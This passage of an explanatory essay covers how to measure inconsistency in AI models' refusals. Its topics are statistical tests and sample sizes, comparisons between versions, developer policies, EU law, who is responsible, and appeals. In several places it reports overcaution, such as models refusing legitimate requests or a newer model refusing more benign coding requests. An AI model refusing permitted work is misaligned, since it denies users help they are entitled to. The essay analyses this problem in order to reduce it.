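| How the tester gets 300 replies | Chance of seeing no failures |
|---|---|
| 300 prompts, one run each | 0.2% |
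| 30 prompts, ten runs each | 55% |
| One prompt, 300 runs | 98% |

Runs of one prompt are usually similar but not identical. With m prompts and k runs of each, a common approximation is

equivalent number of independent trials = mk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same prompt. If ρ is 0.5, then 30 prompts with ten runs each are worth about 55 independent trials, and the upper limit rises to about 5%. A tester still needs repeated runs to detect flips, so a good test has many prompts as well as several runs of each.

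A low failure rate also limits pairwise disagreement, to about 2% on average if the model wrongly answers 1% of the time. This limit applies only to the tested configuration and similar requests, and it depends on how many failures the judge catches. If the judge catches only four in five, the true failure rate could be as high as 1.2% even when the judge finds no failures in 300 requests.

OpenAI added a similar caution about its alignment tests to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, saying that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

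### Testing whether two versions behave differently

An auditor who compares two versions of a model has to separate real changes from sampling noise. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose a method that needs no access to the model's weights:

1. Collect k replies to the same request from each version.
2. Convert each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Calculate how similar the old version's replies are to one another, and how similar they are to the new version's replies.
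3. Measure the distance T between these two sets of similarities.
4. Shuffle all 2k replies into two random groups, recalculate T, and repeat this B times.

The result is a p-value:

p = (1 + number of shuffles with T at least as large as the original) / (1 + B)

A small p-value means shuffling rarely produces a distance this large, so the versions probably differ. The same method can compare two wordings of a request.

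For refusals, an auditor could use a simpler statistic, the difference between the two versions' refusal counts. Suppose the old version refuses a request in nine of ten runs and the new one in three of ten. Randomly shuffling the runs between versions would produce a difference at least that large only 2% of the time. With counts of nine and seven, the figure would be 58%. The auditor would need roughly 70 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the refusal rate from 90% to 70%.

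An auditor who tests 1,000 requests at a significance threshold of 5% could expect up to 50 false alarms even if nothing had changed. Rauba and colleagues suggest dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.005% here. With ten runs of each request per version, only a complete reversal, such as from ten refusals to none, would then count as a change.

An auditor who only wants to know whether anything has changed between versions can test all the requests together. The auditor squares the difference in refusal counts for each request, adds up the squares, and compares the total with the totals produced by repeatedly shuffling replies between versions within each request. Squaring keeps new refusals from cancelling out lost ones, as happens in an average refusal rate.

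Refusal labels do not work well with the original statistic. Suppose two replies have a similarity of 1 if they have the same label and 0 if they don't. If the old version refuses with probability p and the new one with probability q, the expected difference between the two average similarities is

(q − p)(1 − 2p)

This is zero whenever p is 0.5, so the test would miss any change on a request that the old version refused half the time, which is the least stable kind of request. Comparing refusal counts avoids the problem.

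Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that two versions behave alike. Rauba and colleagues compared eight models with GPT-4 and found significant differences for only two, neither of which was GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019. When they told a model to answer a health question as a doctor or nurse, the change was significant with three embeddings but not with a fourth. With prompts of 800 tokens or more, they found no significant effect even from telling the model to act as a comedian.

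To show that two versions are nearly equivalent, an auditor would need to set a tolerance and then collect enough data to show that the difference is within it.

### What developers promise about refusals

When OpenAI released an earlier Model Spec in 2025, it said the document was meant to cover every reason its models should refuse. A user could therefore argue that a refusal for any other reason was a mistake. OpenAI also says that clear public rules help people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature, and that specific guidance reduces variation across similar prompts. By that standard, if the rules clearly settle whether a model should refuse a request, it is a bug when the decision changes between nearly equivalent models or settings.

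OpenAI introduced the current Model Spec on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous version and found the order of authority between OpenAI, developers and users fundamentally unchanged. The revision puts more emphasis on judgment, including about when a model should ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative.

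OpenAI's Model Spec also has a new subsection on how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This could make arbitrary refusals harder to prove. If Ana's saved conversations show that she is a security analyst and Ben's do not, the model may have a legitimate reason to answer only her. An auditor would have to compare accounts with the same history, or with none.

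OpenAI calls the Model Spec a target and usually writes it to describe behaviour up to three months ahead. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI acknowledged that current models do not yet fully reflect the October revision (*OpenAI更新《模型规范》*, 2026). Users can hold the company to the document as a statement of what it intends, but not as a guarantee about each reply.

Anthropic gives its models more room for judgment. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally prefer good values and judgment to strict rules, and accept that this makes behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate. They favour firm rules where mistakes would be severe enough that predictability becomes critical. They also acknowledge that Claude may not always behave as intended, and commit Anthropic to being open about when it doesn't, for example in system cards.

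The constitution treats excessive caution as a real downside, so a wrongly refused user can cite the stated aim of avoiding it. A breach is harder to prove where the model is supposed to weigh several considerations, because two different decisions could each be defensible even if only chance determined which one the user got.

OpenAI also publishes a test of how well its models follow the Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe 596 prompts covering 225 parts of the document, an average of fewer than three per part. GPT-5 Thinking scores the model's response to each prompt five times from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant. Repeated scoring reduces the effect of the judge's inconsistency, but measuring the model's inconsistency would require sampling more responses to each prompt.

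Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores do not weight prompts by importance or by how often such cases arise. With 596 prompts, a score of 89% has a sampling margin of about 2.5 percentage points either way, so the later GPT-5.4 Thinking's score of 87% is little reason on its own to think it worse. But the two models could differ in compliance on anywhere from 2% to 24% of the prompts, depending on how many failures they share.

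Some system cards report margins of error and settings. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of benign requests, plus or minus 0.09 percentage points, with separate figures for standard and extended thinking. Claude Opus 4 refused 0.05%, plus or minus 0.07 points, so the test did not show a clear difference between the two models. At a refusal rate of 0.08%, two replies to the same request could conflict at most 0.16% of the time on average. That is reassuring for ordinary requests like those in the test, but replies to borderline requests could conflict much more often.

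More recent cards describe changes in both kinds of error. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that in Claude Code, its coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and had fewer unnecessary refusals. As with quantized copies, many more decisions could have changed than these averages show.

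### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or assessing credit. Article 15 requires these systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. A general chatbot that declines to explain a malicious program would not normally fall under either article.

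Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, which they can meet by following a voluntary code of practice. Chan explains that Measure 7.1 of the code requires them to submit their model specifications to the EU's AI Office. They may also have to document how well their models follow the parts of those specifications that concern systemic risks, such as harmful manipulation. Chan thinks this duty probably does not extend to other behaviour, so it could cover a model's occasional help with a dangerous attack but probably not its occasional refusal to answer a harmless question.

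Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to give reasons when it restricts content a user has provided, or suspends its service or the user's account, because the content is illegal or breaks the service's terms. Article 20 requires online platforms to let users complain about such decisions, and platforms must not decide those complaints by automated systems alone.

The duty in Article 17 applies to hosting services, which the Act defines as services that store information provided by users at their request. A chatbot mainly generates text, and a refusal usually withholds an answer rather than removing something the user posted. A lawyer could argue that blocking a prompt suspends part of the service, but the duty probably does not cover an ordinary refusal. It fits better when a provider suspends someone's account or removes a custom chatbot that the person has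 published. Classifying a chatbot as a search engine would not be enough to trigger the duty.

Chan describes a US executive order that requires models bought by the federal government to be truthful and open about ideological judgments. The order and its guidance do not cover other behaviour.

### Who could answer for a flip

The developer trains the model, the host runs it, and the deployer builds the product that people use. One company does all three for ChatGPT, but an open model may involve three separate companies. The table shows who usually controls each cause of a flip and which records would help identify it.

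| Cause | Who usually controls it | Useful record |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Developer | Exact model version |
| Unclear rule | Developer | Policy version and the rule applied |
| Quantization | Whoever made or chose the copy | Number format and conversion method |
| Batching | Host | Serving software, hardware and batch size |
| Random sampling | Deployer | Temperature and seed |
| System prompt | Deployer | Version of the instructions |
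| Separate filter | Whoever runs the filter | Filter version, score and threshold |

Training may leave a legitimate request near the boundary between an answer and a refusal, rounding may move it closer, and sampling may then produce the refusal. The developer, the host and the deployer could each blame the others. It would be reasonable to hold the developer responsible for poor decisions in the configuration it tested, the host for changes its copy introduces, and the deployer for its own settings and instructions. The deployer should also be the user's first contact, since users often do not know which other companies are involved.

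Deployers could also publish their own policies. Chan suggests these might be more useful than the developer's, because a company that builds a legal or medical product knows more about the requests it will receive.

### Records, notices and appeals

To contest a refusal, Ben needs to know whether the model or a filter stopped his request, which rule applied, and how to appeal. A useful notice would include this information. If the refusal came from a model that samples its words, the notice could also include a warning that another attempt might get a different decision. For dangerous requests, a developer might withhold some of these details so that attackers cannot use them.

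The records do not need to include the text of the conversation, which may be private. The operator could store the configuration, time and decision under a reference number, and ask Ben to resubmit his question if he appeals. It could then run the question several more times to estimate how often that configuration refuses it, without having to recreate the original reply.

An automatic appeal could use the majority decision from five new replies. In the earlier comparison, two models each refuse 200 of 1,000 people at first. After appeals, the inconsistent model would still refuse about 12 of its 200, but the consistent one would refuse all 200 again. A person would need to review those cases.

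Deciding appeals by vote would give attackers little help, but the operator would still need to limit repeated appeals.

Outsiders also need evidence that the records are accurate. Chan suggests verifying that a live system prompt matches the published one through hardware-signed attestation, in which a processor certifies what software is running. An operator could extend this to the model version and number format. Chan notes that attestation might slow the service and publishing too much detail about monitoring could help attackers.

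### Whether rare flips justify the cost

A developer could reasonably object that all this is too expensive for a rare problem. In Kadadekar's first batching study, only about 0.16% of labels really changed. If deterministic serving makes every request 30% more expensive, preventing one such change costs as much as answering about 190 requests normally, while asking again costs as much as answering one. The money might do more good if spent on reducing harmful answers or mistaken refusals that happen every time.

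This is a strong argument against deterministic serving for every chatbot, but a much weaker one against better testing. Running 3,000 prompts ten times each takes 30,000 replies, about 0.001% of the messages ChatGPT received each day in mid-2025. Recording the configuration adds little to the cost of these runs, although having people review the results and appeals would cost more.

Publishing the results has risks. Chan warns that pressure to demonstrate compliance could lead developers to write vaguer policies or leave out behaviour that is hard to achieve. A developer could also raise its consistency score by refusing more, so it would need to publish both error rates alongside any flip rate.

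The comparison with asking again also assumes that someone notices the mistake. Ben knows that he got a refusal, but a user who gets a dangerous answer that the model would normally refuse has no reason to complain. The developer has to rely on testing and monitoring to catch those flips.
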